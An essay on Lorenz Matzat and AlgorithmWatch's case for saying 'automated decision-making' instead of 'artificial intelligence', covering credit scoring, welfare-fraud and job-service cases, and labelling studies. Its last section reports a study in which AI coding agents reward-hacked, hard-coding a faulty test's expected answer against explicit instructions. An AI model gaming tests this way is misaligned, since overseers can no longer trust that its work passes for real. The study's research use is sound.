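# Lorenz Matzat and the case for saying "automated decision-making" instead of "artificial intelligence"

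## Who proposed the term and what it means

Automated decision-making (ADM) means letting software prepare or carry out a decision. A bank uses ADM when a program sorts its loan applications, and so does a police force that plans its patrols from computer forecasts of crime. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin that investigates such systems and campaigns for rules on their use, has promoted the term since 2016. From 2019 at the latest, people at AlgorithmWatch also recommended it as a replacement for "artificial intelligence" (AI), which they consider vague and too suggestive of a machine with a will of its own. One of them, the German data journalist and AlgorithmWatch co-founder Lorenz Matzat, did so in his essay in *Medienbildung für alle*, a German collection on media education (Brüggemann, Eder and Tillmann, 2019).

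### Matzat and the founding of AlgorithmWatch

Matzat studied political science and worked as a freelance journalist and in adult education. In 2011 he co-founded OpenDataCity, a data journalism agency in Berlin, according to *Lorenz Matzat*, his speaker profile for the free-software conference SFSCON. He also founded Lokaler, a company that supplied newspapers and magazines with mapping software.

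Data journalists start from a dataset and often publish it as an interactive graphic. Venohr describes one such project in *The Tell-All Telephone*. Malte Spitz, a Green politician, had sued Deutsche Telekom for the records of his own mobile phone, and the news site Zeit Online wanted to show what could be learned from them. The records filled 35,831 spreadsheet rows. Matzat and his colleague Michael Kreil worked out how to extract locations from them. Each phone mast had three antennas, each covering a third of a circle, and the records included the phone's direction from the mast. With a map of the masts, the team could locate Spitz for every minute of 181 days. The project won a Grimme Online Award, a German prize for online journalism.

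In his 2019 essay, Matzat compares data journalism with a related method, algorithmic accountability. Data journalists study the dataset, while journalists who practise algorithmic accountability study what people do with data, from how they commission and design software to its effects in daily use, so that those behind the software have to explain and answer for it. The American journalism researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos had outlined the method in a 2014 report. Spielkamp (2017) writes in *AlgorithmWatch* that this report prompted the conversations among four people that led to the organisation's founding.

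Matthias Spielkamp, a journalist who had founded the online magazine iRights.info, described the founding of Algorithmwatch in an interview with Odenthal (2018). He had spent four years seeking money for workshops on what journalists could contribute to algorithmic accountability, but the donors he approached did not see the point. He then applied to the Volkswagen Foundation with Matzat and Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist at the technical university in Kaiserslautern. Their proposal, which included a project on predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime, was rejected. Some time later Matzat wrote to Spielkamp that he had reserved "Algorithmwatch" as a Twitter name and web domain, which persuaded Spielkamp to go ahead. The founders wrote and published a mission statement and a manifesto before they had any funding, hoping to attract it, and received money a year later.

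That is one founder's recollection, but other records fit it. AlgorithmWatch (2016) announced its launch on 4 May 2016, with links to both documents. *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (Bruns, 2025) contains notes on a keynote in which Spielkamp again described an unpaid start and a public debut at re:publica, a digital conference. The slides of *Democracy in the Age of Algorithms* (Zweig, 2016) present the manifesto and name the fourth founder, Lorena Jaume-Palasí, then a legal philosopher at the University of Munich. A later AlgorithmWatch press release gives the founding year as 2017, which is probably when the founders turned their initiative into a non-profit company, which Matzat and Spielkamp then ran.

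Matzat was head of research and development at AlgorithmWatch until early 2022, according to his profile page there, *Lorenz Matzat*. By then he had become a visiting professor at the University of Leipzig, and he went on to work on a journalism platform in Switzerland. He kept his share in the company when he left its daily business, but AlgorithmWatch's current list, *Shareholders*, no longer includes him.

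### Algorithms, rules and learned weights

An algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a problem. Zweig (2016), in *Virtuelle öffentliche Räume*, adds that for a programmer, the instructions must be detailed enough to turn into code, and the code must produce the correct output for every valid input in finite time. A route planner takes roads, distances, traffic jams, a start and a destination as input and outputs the best route. Before anyone can write the algorithm, someone has to decide what "best" means. Zweig calls this step modelling, which means choosing a mathematical problem to stand for an everyday question.

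The choice can affect people who never use the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas of Automation*, a survey of ADM in Germany, opens with the example of Wanzer, a small town near the former East German border. After Germany introduced a motorway toll for lorries, navigation software began sending drivers through Wanzer because the detour saved a few euros and added little time. The lorries brought noise and exhaust fumes to the residents, who had no say in the routing.

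A loan check shows the difference between two ways of building such software. Suppose a bank offers small loans online and asks applicants about their income, debts and any missed repayments. The bank's staff might write two rules: refuse anyone who has missed a repayment in the past two years, and refuse anyone whose instalments would exceed a third of their income. A program that applies these rules is a rule-based system. It may be only a few lines long, and a clerk applying the rules by hand would reach the same results.

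Alternatively, the staff could use machine learning. They would supply records of past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and the software would use them to calculate how much weight to give to income, debts and missed repayments. It would then give each new applicant a score, a number that predicts behaviour. Neural networks are a family of machine-learning methods that use very many such weights in connected layers. Even their developers often cannot explain how a network arrived at a particular result.

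Zweig explains the learning step with software that predicts which offenders will commit another crime. The program ranks past offenders under different weightings, keeps the weighting that places the most actual reoffenders near the top, and applies it to new cases. Zweig reports that one such algorithm, from Oregon, correctly ordered 72 out of 100 pairs, each consisting of a person who reoffended and a person who did not. But judges rule on individuals, and since only about a fifth of the offenders reoffend, many people near the top of such a list would never do so.

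Matzat points out that the term "artificial intelligence" is more than sixty years old and that in the 1980s it described expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists. By 2019 most people who used it meant machine learning and neural networks. Spielkamp (2019), in *Mind The Algorithm*, describes what is called AI as statistical processes whose results give the impression of human thought. The term ADM applies regardless of technique, so the bank's loan check counts as ADM whether it uses two handwritten rules or a neural network. The two terms therefore overlap, and AlgorithmWatch concedes in the *Atlas* that one could also call many of its examples AI applications.

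### The manifesto's definition

AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto* is half a page long and uses the term "algorithmic decision making", an earlier wording for the same thing. It does not mention artificial intelligence. The four founders state five principles. ADM is never neutral. Its creators, who include more people than the designer, are responsible for its results. ADM has to be intelligible, so that people can follow how it reaches its results and subject it to democratic control. Democratic societies have a duty to achieve this through technology, regulation and oversight bodies. People have to decide how much of their freedom to hand over.

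The founders define automated decision-making as a chain of steps. Someone designs a procedure for gathering data, gathers the data, and designs algorithms to analyse them. An interpretation model then gives the result a meaning, and a decision-making model determines what automatically happens next. The founders describe both models as "human-defined".

In the loan check, the bank designs an application form, collects the answers and has programmers write code to analyse them. Suppose the analysis gives one applicant the value 0.08. Somebody has set an interpretation model, under which this value means an eight per cent risk of default, and a decision-making model, under which the bank refuses applicants whose risk exceeds five per cent. The software therefore sends a refusal, but with a limit of ten per cent the same applicant would have had the loan. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp (2017) write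 more generally, in *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support*, that the patterns software finds are statements of probability and that people draw the conclusions.

In her launch slides, Zweig drew a "long chain of responsibility": researchers develop a method, computer scientists program it, institutions and companies collect data, data scientists choose the method and the data, and an institution or company decides what to do with the result. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp published a similar diagram a year later and commented that all these actors influence the outcome and so share responsibility for it.

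Taken literally, the manifesto's definition excludes systems that only inform a human decision, because its last step is automatic action. It would not cover a case where a loan officer looks at the score and then makes up her own mind. Nor would it cover COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit further crimes, since a judge still passes the sentence. The founders evidently did not want to leave such cases out. AlgorithmWatch's *Mission Statement* also covers processes that predict or prescribe human action, and Matzat treats COMPAS as a leading example of ADM.

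### The definition of 2019

In two 2019 publications, AlgorithmWatch replaced the chain with a list of components. *Automating Society*, a survey of twelve EU countries published in January, describes an ADM system as a "socio-technological framework". The more usual term is "socio-technical system", which means a technology considered together with the people, institutions and rules around it. The *Atlas* repeated the definition in April with small changes. In this definition, an ADM system has four parts: a decision-making model, the code that makes the model computable, the data that go into the code, and the political and economic setting in which people develop, buy and use the system.

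For the bank, the decision-making model is its idea of a good borrower, including the features it looks at and the risk it will accept. The code carries out that idea. The data are the answers on the application form and, if the bank uses machine learning, old loan records. The setting includes why the bank automated its loan checks, perhaps to close branches, and where its scores come from. The bank may buy them from a credit agency, such as Schufa in Germany, without knowing how the agency calculates them. The setting also includes whether a refused applicant can reach an employee with the power to reverse the refusal.

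This fourth part is the main addition. The manifesto's chain begins with the design of the data collection, after somebody has already decided to automate. The 2019 definition includes that earlier decision in the system. AlgorithmWatch illustrates the difference with SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. An investigator would want to know what data SyRI used and whether its model was biased, but also why the government wanted it, which can't be learned from the code. The reason might have been that no other method could cope with the problem, that budget cuts had left too few case workers, or that ministers wished to push poor people into low-paid jobs. The definition also implies that two banks with identical software and data can have different ADM systems if only one has staff review every refusal.

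The 2019 texts also close the gap in the manifesto, so that the definition now clearly covers a loan officer who consults a score. *Automating Society* explicitly includes decision support. It describes delegation in two stages: people hand a decision, partly or completely, to another person or company, who then uses an automatically executed model to act on it. On this account, only the execution passes to the machine, not the decision itself. The *Atlas* is worded more loosely, saying that people delegate to machines the task of preparing decisions or even of implementing them.

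Such a wide definition makes it unclear whether some systems count. *Automating Society* admits that its framework was at an early stage, that contributors had argued about which examples fitted it, and that the editors had mostly included doubtful cases. In his essay for Brüggemann and colleagues, Matzat wonders, without settling the question, whether the software that calculates German unemployment benefits already counts.

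### Who wrote which text

The four founders wrote the manifesto together. Spielkamp edited *Automating Society* and signed its introduction with Brigitte Alfter, who coordinated the research, and Ralph Müller-Eiselt of the Bertelsmann Foundation, which was a partner in the project. The introduction explains why the authors prefer "automated decision-making" to "artificial intelligence". The imprint of *Automating Society* does not list Matzat. Spielkamp alone wrote *Mind The Algorithm*, which first appeared in the Austrian newspaper *Die Presse* in July 2019.

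Matzat edited AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas of Automation* (2019), according to its imprint, which lists Spielkamp among seven contributors. The survey comes with a database of about 150 entries on organisations, regulations, software and technologies. It focuses on systems that affect participation (in German, *Teilhabe*), meaning access to public goods and services and the ability to exercise one's rights. The survey's introduction has an unsigned section headed "Why not speak of Artificial Intelligence?" Several sentences in that section closely match sentences in Matzat's essay, including the remark that some people credit AI with almost magical abilities, so he may well have drafted the section.

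The essay is the only text from 2019 in which Matzat speaks for himself about the terminology, and he devotes two paragraphs of its seven pages to it. He writes that what matters for society is that people now delegate the preparation and even the implementation of decisions to machines, some highly complex and others quite simple. He therefore finds "systems of automated decision-making" the more suitable term, and cites *Automating Society* for it.

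## The case for speaking of automated decision-making

In its 2019 texts, AlgorithmWatch gives five reasons for avoiding the term "AI". Matzat gives three of them in his essay: the term is vague, it raises a disputed question about machine intelligence, and it poorly describes the simple programs that also prepare decisions. The *Atlas*, which he edited, adds that people lose sight of who is responsible, and that talk of superintelligence distracts them from decisions they have already handed to software.

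### A vague term

In his essay for Brüggemann and colleagues, Matzat complains that people outside the field use "AI" loosely. He writes that the term has covered nearly everything to do with digitalisation since the German government published its AI strategy in late 2018. Someone who hears that a public authority "uses AI" therefore learns little, because the authority might have bought a chatbot or a program that prepares refusals of benefits.

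Matzat also connects the term "artificial intelligence" with inflated hopes. He notes that people had recently expected AI to bring self-driving cars soon, but that by 2019 nobody knew when they would come. Driverless taxis have since gone into service in several cities, so this example is now somewhat less convincing.

The vagueness affects public debate too. AlgorithmWatch found it hard to list the organisations that shape the German discussion of ADM, because most of that discussion takes place under the wider heading of AI, a keyword that industry associations often use in lobbying. AlgorithmWatch's *Peeking into the Black Box* cites a 2018 Reuters Institute analysis of more than 700 British media reports on AI. About 60 per cent of the reports dealt with the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, twice as many as from scientific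 institutions. These figures show that industry's view dominated the coverage, but not whether a different term would have changed that.

Matzat proposes looking at what the software does, and names four operations: prioritising, classifying, finding connections and filtering. He writes that nearly all the programs companies sell as machine learning perform one or more of these. The *Atlas* contains examples of each. Hospitals rank patients waiting for a donor organ, an employment service divides job seekers into groups, another program matches job seekers with vacancies, and YouTube's upload filters block videos. Once people know the operation, they can ask specific questions, such as what puts one patient ahead of another.

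### Autonomy and intention

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society 2019* (2019) argues that the word "intelligence" suggests a human-like autonomy and intention that nobody should ascribe to a machine procedure. Matzat writes more cautiously that it is disputed whether machines can have such qualities. Spielkamp denies that they can, arguing that a computer that beats a person at chess has no purpose of its own.

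He explains the point with an automated car that recognises obstacles and steers around them. If the car has a learning system, it will get better at recognising obstacles, but the decision to avoid them is still the developers'. In the summary of the *Atlas*, AlgorithmWatch says more generally that the software only selects from options that people have set in advance. The loan check fits this description, since the bank has fixed both possible outcomes, a loan or a refusal.

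The introduction to the *Atlas* also says that the AI of its day was very far from human capability. That comparison quickly became outdated, but Spielkamp's argument does not depend on it, because a system can be very capable and still pursue a purpose that somebody else gave it.

### Simple software and a refused loan

People debating AI can easily overlook programs that few would call intelligent. AlgorithmWatch argues that simple rule-based procedures, such as scoring, can have a major impact on people's lives. It also reports in the *Atlas* that the ADM systems in use at the time rarely contained neural networks.

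AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes such a case. It is the only article listed on Matzat's AlgorithmWatch profile page, but it is an excerpt from *Automating Society*, whose imprint does not name him. He may have prepared it for the website without doing the research.

In July 2015 a man in his thirties wanted to buy building materials online on credit. He spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated part of Finland. Svea Ekonomi, a finance company, turned him down. When he asked why, the company first said it did not have to give reasons, then said it had relied on a statistical credit rating.

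The company had used its own records, a national register of payment defaults and a score from an outside firm. Neither the records nor the register showed any missed payments by the applicant, and nobody had asked about his income. That left the score, which depended on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence.

The scoring system calculated how many people in each population group had poor credit records and gave members of the group points accordingly. Men received fewer points than women because they defaulted more often, and Finnish speakers received fewer than Swedish speakers. The article does not give the point values, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a woman gets 10 points and a man 7, a Swedish speaker 10 and a Finnish speaker 7, and the applicant's age and address add another 8. As a Finnish-speaking man, he has 22 points. If the company requires 24,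 it refuses him, but it would lend to a Finnish-speaking woman or a Swedish-speaking man with otherwise identical details, since each would have 25. The real applicant would likewise have met the company's criteria as a woman or as a Swedish speaker.

A clerk could do this with a printed table and a pencil. Even so, Kirsi Pimiä, Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, spoke of "statistical mathematics and artificial intelligence" when commenting on the case in a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Her wording lends some support to Matzat's complaint that people use the term "artificial intelligence" loosely.

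Pimiä's office investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In March 2018 the tribunal found that Svea Ekonomi had committed multiple discrimination. It held the lender responsible, although another firm had supplied the score. AlgorithmWatch explains that a lender may still calculate a score for someone with no individual credit history, but may not refuse credit based on that score alone. Pimiä told the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset that asking an applicant's sex is not in itself a problem.

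The tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of 100,000 euros if the company continued it. Svea Ekonomi objected that no outside body should set its credit criteria and announced an appeal, but never filed one. The ruling helped future applicants more than it helped the man himself. The Ombudsman had asked only for the ban and the conditional fine, and neither her statement nor AlgorithmWatch's article mentions a loan or compensation for him. The ruling came more than two and a half years after he had tried to buy building materials.

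### Responsibility and the Austrian job service

The *Atlas* gives responsibility as its main reason for changing the term. AlgorithmWatch wants the wording to make clear that those who commission, develop and introduce a system remain responsible for the decisions made with it. Spielkamp warns against the excuse "That's what the computer decided", which he thinks people use out of helplessness or to mislead. Matzat mentions the German diesel scandal, in which manufacturers had engine software programmed to lower exhaust emissions during tests. Managers and engineers had planned the fraud that the software carried out.

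Spielkamp's chief example is the Austrian public employment service, the AMS. It commissioned a statistical model that estimated an unemployed person's chance of finding work from data such as education, gender, age, nationality and previous employment. The model placed each person in a group with high, medium or low chances. The AMS planned to give more support to the middle group and less to the other two, to use its money more efficiently. Spielkamp calls the algorithm a mechanism for carrying out this political decision, and says the people who made the decision must justify it.

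He is clearly right about the distribution of support. A forecast that somebody will struggle to find work does not determine whether that person should get more help or less. With the same model and three groups, the AMS could have spent most of its money on the people with the lowest chances.

The forecast itself is a harder case. The model's weights were derived from the recent labour market, in which women with care duties had worse chances than men with children. Nobody at the AMS had to decide to rate these women lower, because the calculation produced that result. Spielkamp replies that people decided to base support on these figures, and so to perpetuate an existing injustice. This makes them responsible for using the result, though in a weaker sense than if they had written the lower rating into a rule. In a law article on the case, Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) note that public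 administrations turn to such systems for efficiency and objectivity. Spielkamp attacks the hope of objectivity, because figures that describe the labour market correctly can still be an unfair basis for deciding whom to help.

Austria's data protection authority banned the AMS system in August 2020 because it saw no sufficient legal basis for processing the data. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH) ordered it to reconsider the case. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports its reasoning that the advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the software, so this was not the kind of automated decision that European data protection law prohibits. The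 VwGH had noted in its judgment that the AMS issued guidelines and trained its advisers so that they would not accept the results unquestioned.

The victory had no practical effect. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had been forced to delete all the data in 2020, and the project has not been revived. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that AMS head Johannes Kopf said the agency now had confirmation that it had acted legally, and that he accused critics of being hostile to technology.

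The court had to establish whether software or an adviser decided each case, and it found that the advisers did. This supports AlgorithmWatch less than it first appears to, because the advisers come last in the chain. Spielkamp wants to know who chose to favour the middle group, and the ruling does not address that choice.

Matzat's essay also gives a reason for caution about relying on the adviser's final decision. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees uses software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to check where the person comes from. The office put the error rate at 20 per cent. A human official decides on the application, but Matzat points out that the false assessments feed into those decisions. The *Atlas* adds that the rate may since have fallen to 15 per cent, and that the office had used the procedure about 6,000 times by November 2018. At either rate, officials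 would have received roughly a thousand wrong results.

### Superintelligence and present decisions

The argument about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields, comes from the recommendations in the *Atlas*. Matzat's essay does not mention it. In the recommendations, AlgorithmWatch writes that AI dominates public debate, and that the extreme scenarios people often bring up hide the fact that decisions affecting people's participation in society are already being delegated to software.

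AlgorithmWatch still argues this way. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it objects that people who assume superintelligence will come treat it as a fixed condition for all other policy, when whether to build it is itself a policy choice. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to methods that multiply a small probability of human extinction by an enormous number of future people, because no present violation of rights can outweigh the result. Both texts use the term "AI" throughout, so they keep the argument about attention without following the advice about terminology.

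Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, goes further and sees a business strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, he argues that company executives talk about the end of civilisation so that documented problems such as discrimination look small. He points out that a European Commission document from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, whereas the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's warning in September 2023 and later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence of events does not prove causation, and Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. The *Atlas* also does not measure how much attention the extreme scenarios take away from ordinary software.

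### What to ask about SyRI

SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, is the kind of present-day delegation of decisions that AlgorithmWatch has in mind. It combined data from different government agencies and used an algorithm to pick out suspected fraudsters. Someone who thinks of it as AI may consider only its accuracy and bias. Looking at the whole system also means asking what the government's motives are and whether it may lawfully use the data in this way.

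The answers would call for different remedies. If the model is biased, programmers may be able to correct it. If the government automated the work because it lacked staff, it could hire more people. If it wanted to put pressure on poor people, a more accurate model would serve that aim better, so opponents would have to fight the policy itself.

People can pursue many of these questions without the code. That mattered in the Netherlands, where the government kept SyRI's algorithm secret. Spielkamp reports that a network of civil society organisations learned nothing from a freedom of information request and went to court. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government abandoned the system.

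### What Matzat wants in practice

Matzat does not want to stop automation. Handing tasks to machines can save money and relieve people of dull work, he writes, and it can make choices such as those among job applicants fairer where it keeps out moods and prejudices. He does not reject in principle even the systems that authorities use to predict crime, detect welfare fraud or monitor children's welfare. He worries that these systems may be badly made and exclude people for belonging to a certain group. The *Atlas* similarly credits two centuries of automation with enormous social progress.

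Matzat's main demand is intelligibility. He supports a duty to label automated decisions, but a person who knows that software was involved still does not know whether it treated them fairly. Publishing the code would not be enough either, because nobody can follow how a complex system works without further information, such as the data used to train it. He therefore wants documentation of how the algorithm works. He also welcomes the idea of explaining decisions to the people affected, though he notes that an explanation is of little use to someone who has been run over by an automated car.

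A second case against Svea Ekonomi shows what a right to an explanation can achieve. The complaint, from another customer, concerned an upper age limit for credit. He was 83, according to GDPR Register, a data protection company. According to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman rejected the limit and ordered the company to tell him the logic of its automated decision, the part it had played in the refusal and its consequences for him. The company also had to improve its notices to customers, because applicants could not understand from them the grounds for a decision.

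Matzat thinks that until there are suitable laws, society depends on algorithmic accountability, Diakopoulos's method of investigation. Matzat's model is the American newsroom ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica used a freedom of information request to obtain the risk scores of more than 18,000 people from one Florida county and compared the predictions with what happened later. Only about 20 per cent of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so. The program also wrongly predicted reoffending almost twice as often for black people as for white people. Its developer, Northpointe, disputed the analysis but would not disclose how it calculated the scores, so the reporters could show that the errors fell unequally but not why. For Matzat, this is why the data and algorithms behind such systems have to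 be accessible.

Reporters later got further in Rotterdam, where, according to AlgorithmWatch, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* obtained the city's model for predicting welfare fraud, together with training data and user manuals. They found that being a woman, being a parent and speaking poor Dutch all raised a person's risk score considerably. Such investigations are slow and expensive, and few German newsrooms attempt them. Kayser-Bril once showed that Google's image recognition mistook a device in a black man's hand for a weapon, but not in a white person's. He no longer does such tests, which he regards as free quality control for the companies.

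Journalists can only investigate systems they know about. The *Atlas* therefore recommends that German municipalities, states and the federal government keep a register of the software they use, recording how automated each program is and how it affects participation. The need for a register became clear during the research. A parliamentary question had revealed that the German employment agency had a tool for calculating people's chances on the labour market, available to at least 12,500 users, but AlgorithmWatch could not find out how it worked. A register would also help the authorities, whose staff do not always notice how far a program has already determined a decision they are supposed to make.

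On supervision, Matzat's essay only mentions the demand for an "algorithm TÜV", named after the organisations that inspect German cars. The *Atlas* doubts that one institution could deal with every sector and would rather extend the powers of existing regulators. Germany already has an authority that oversees medical devices, including diagnostic software, and a 2013 law that requires risk controls for high-speed computer trading in shares. But the *Atlas* admits that many existing regulators lack the staff and expertise to examine complex systems, and apparently also the will.

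Matzat was writing for teachers, so he also suggests exercises. Pupils could build a sorting process out of Lego, or agree on a chain of decisions and then walk through it themselves, each taking the path that matches their own characteristics.

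## Objections, and the case for keeping "artificial intelligence"

AlgorithmWatch developed its vocabulary for loan checks, job services and welfare fraud detection, where software sorts people and someone then acts on the result. Much of the software it now investigates generates text and images instead.

### Harm without a decision

Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, generated pictures of real people, including children, in bikinis without their consent. The harm came from the pictures themselves, not from a decision to refuse these people something or pick them out for an inspection. If setting the colour of each pixel counts as a decision, then every program makes decisions all the time, and the word no longer distinguishes one kind of software from another.

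General-purpose models make the problem harder. A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text which words plausibly follow one another. In the loan example, the bank chose a limit of five per cent, which a refused applicant can dispute. The developer of a language model chooses nothing so specific, because users may ask the same model for a recipe, a poem or an opinion on a job applicant. Some criticism concerns data centres rather than a model's output. AlgorithmWatch accuses the European Commission of keeping the energy and water use of individual data centres secret, under wording that the Commission copied from Microsoft and a lobby group.

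AlgorithmWatch could answer with a case that Spielkamp describes in Forum UE's 2023 article *Diese Auswahl ist im System nicht möglich*. In 1957 IBM began to develop SABRE, a reservation system for American Airlines. After other airlines adopted it, American Airlines manipulated it to favour its own flights, so travellers got the ticket it wanted to sell rather than the cheapest one. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this advantage was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the US government made operators disclose on request how their systems ranked flights. A list of flights is not a decision about the traveller, nor is a picture a decision about the person in it, but people at the airline decided the order of the flights and people at X decided which requests Grok would carry out.

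This reply supports AlgorithmWatch's question about responsibility, but not its term. One can ask who released Grok without calling its pictures automated decisions. The term does fit when somebody uses a general-purpose model for a particular decision. If the bank had a chatbot assess its loan applications, it would be running an ADM system, no matter who developed the model.

AlgorithmWatch's home page introduces its journalism with the question of how automated decision-making affects daily life, but the term does not fit all the stories listed below it. Of three stories from August 2026, one is about predictive policing in the Netherlands, which fits. The other two, which fit less well, are about chatbots that recommend pro-life websites to pregnant people and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

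### Traffic lights and lorry routes

While the term "automated decision-making" (ADM) leaves out harmful pictures, it covers many systems that hardly anyone worries about. A traffic light that responds to sensors in the road meets all four parts of the 2019 definition, since it has a decision-making model, code, data and an authority that bought it. The navigation software that sent lorries through Wanzer meets them too. Matzat complains that "AI" tells people little because it covers nearly everything digital. A critic can object that "ADM" has the same problem because it covers nearly everything automatic.

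AlgorithmWatch filters for this in the *Atlas* by including only what helps or hinders participation. It lists the grounds on which people lose access to goods, services or rights: sex, sexual orientation, age, religion or world view, origin, health and social status. This test includes credit scores and usually excludes traffic lights. The filter is loose, though, because AlgorithmWatch also counts a common public sphere and a functioning ecosystem as relevant to participation. And none of the listed grounds clearly fits the residents of Wanzer, who were affected only because they lived beside a convenient road.

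*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) also finds "artificial intelligence" poorly defined, and uses "probabilistic automation" for systems built on the statistical analysis of large datasets. This narrower term covers the Austrian job service's model and a chatbot, but excludes the bank's two handwritten rules, which AlgorithmWatch also wants people to examine. The paper adds that discussion becomes clearer when people talk about automating specific tasks. That is probably right, but naming the task makes both "ADM" and "AI" clearer. "ADM in lending" is precise enough for most purposes, and "AI in lending" is not much worse.

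### Who makes an automated decision?

A person who hears "automated decision-making" for the first time may well conclude that a machine makes the decision, since the phrase doesn't mention a bank, a ministry or a programmer. In his Forum UE article, Spielkamp himself says that suppliers claim to have systems that make decisions automatically, and that this claim has made the public more attentive and more sceptical. AlgorithmWatch's term comes close to repeating that claim, and it could help an official who wants to blame the computer.

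AlgorithmWatch replies that, under its definition, people make the decision and the machine only executes it. Spielkamp also uses the German word "(Vor-)Entscheiden", or "(pre-)deciding", to include software that prepares a decision for somebody else. This describes the loan check correctly, but most people who see the term in a headline will not know the definition. Researchers can test whether "automated" makes these readers think of a machine with its own will less than "intelligent" does.

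### Experiments with the label

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, came closest to testing whether the choice of term matters. In their first study, 397 people, mostly from the United Kingdom, each rated one of ten terms. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, including "automated system", and also as more complex and capable. This supports AlgorithmWatch's suspicion about the word "intelligence". The choice of term accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in how human-like participants rated the technology. It did not significantly affect whether they expected software or a human to do better at thirteen tasks, such as forecasting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

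In the second study, 622 people each read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version he worked in a factory and was told which machine part to check. In the other he worked in a call centre and was rated on the content and tone of his calls. The researchers called the decision-maker by one of six terms for software or, for comparison, "a manager". Readers judged an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" to be fairer than "artificial intelligence", and trusted both more. Langer and colleagues report no such gain for "automated system".

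The task affected perceived fairness much more than the term did. On a seven-point scale, average fairness ranged from 3.00 to 4.05 across the terms for the call-centre rating, and from 5.56 to 5.91 for the factory assignment.

Every story stated that the decision-maker acted "autonomously without human intervention", and the researchers did not ask who was responsible. However, they do suggest a reason for keeping "AI". They think the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI might have attracted less public interest if they had been called guidelines for trustworthy computer programs, and that a debate about "automated systems" in healthcare might stir less controversy than one about AI. They did not test this. If this is true, it is a problem for AlgorithmWatch, which published the *Atlas* to start a public debate.

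Later researchers did ask about responsibility, though they varied whole descriptions rather than one label. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports an experiment in which participants gave an AI more responsibility for a picture when the text described the AI as an artist rather than an artist's tool. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice on treating a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version the program "made an error", and the other presented it as a tool that a company had designed.

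Petersen and Almor conclude that readers of the first version held the company less responsible, as AlgorithmWatch fears, but the evidence is thin. The company's raw average was in fact slightly higher in the first version, at 72 on a scale from 1 to 100, than in the second, at 69. The effect appears only in a statistical model that adjusts for the students' experience with AI.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger study with 815 Americans. Participants answered comparable questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read text that described the systems in human terms, and others read a plainer version that in places closely follows AlgorithmWatch's advice. For example, where the first version described recommendation systems as influencing what people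 buy, the plainer one described companies as using the systems to influence people.

Participants also ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms. The wording had little or no effect on these rankings. A separate text about the dangers of AI changed some opinions within one session, such as whether AI is good for society, but it did not shift the rankings of users and developers either. A single reading may therefore be too little to change them. Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of such language would have an effect.

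Similarly, when Inie and colleagues asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, human-like descriptions did not make a product more trusted overall. "AI" does seem to sound more human than "automated system", but none of these studies shows that replacing one term with the other changes whom people hold responsible, which is AlgorithmWatch's main reason for making the change.

### Agents that broke a written rule

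AlgorithmWatch's manifesto calls the decision-making model "human-defined". The makers of a learned system define how it trains and what it should achieve, but the system may then behave in ways that nobody specified. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little human direction).

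Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Suppose the task is to add two numbers and the faulty test expects two plus two to make five. An honest agent submits correct code and fails, or reports the fault, while a cheating agent adds a line that returns five for that input. The instructions explicitly prohibited this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

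Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed their teammates' earlier submissions. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. The cause was one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that any code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and did not receive it.

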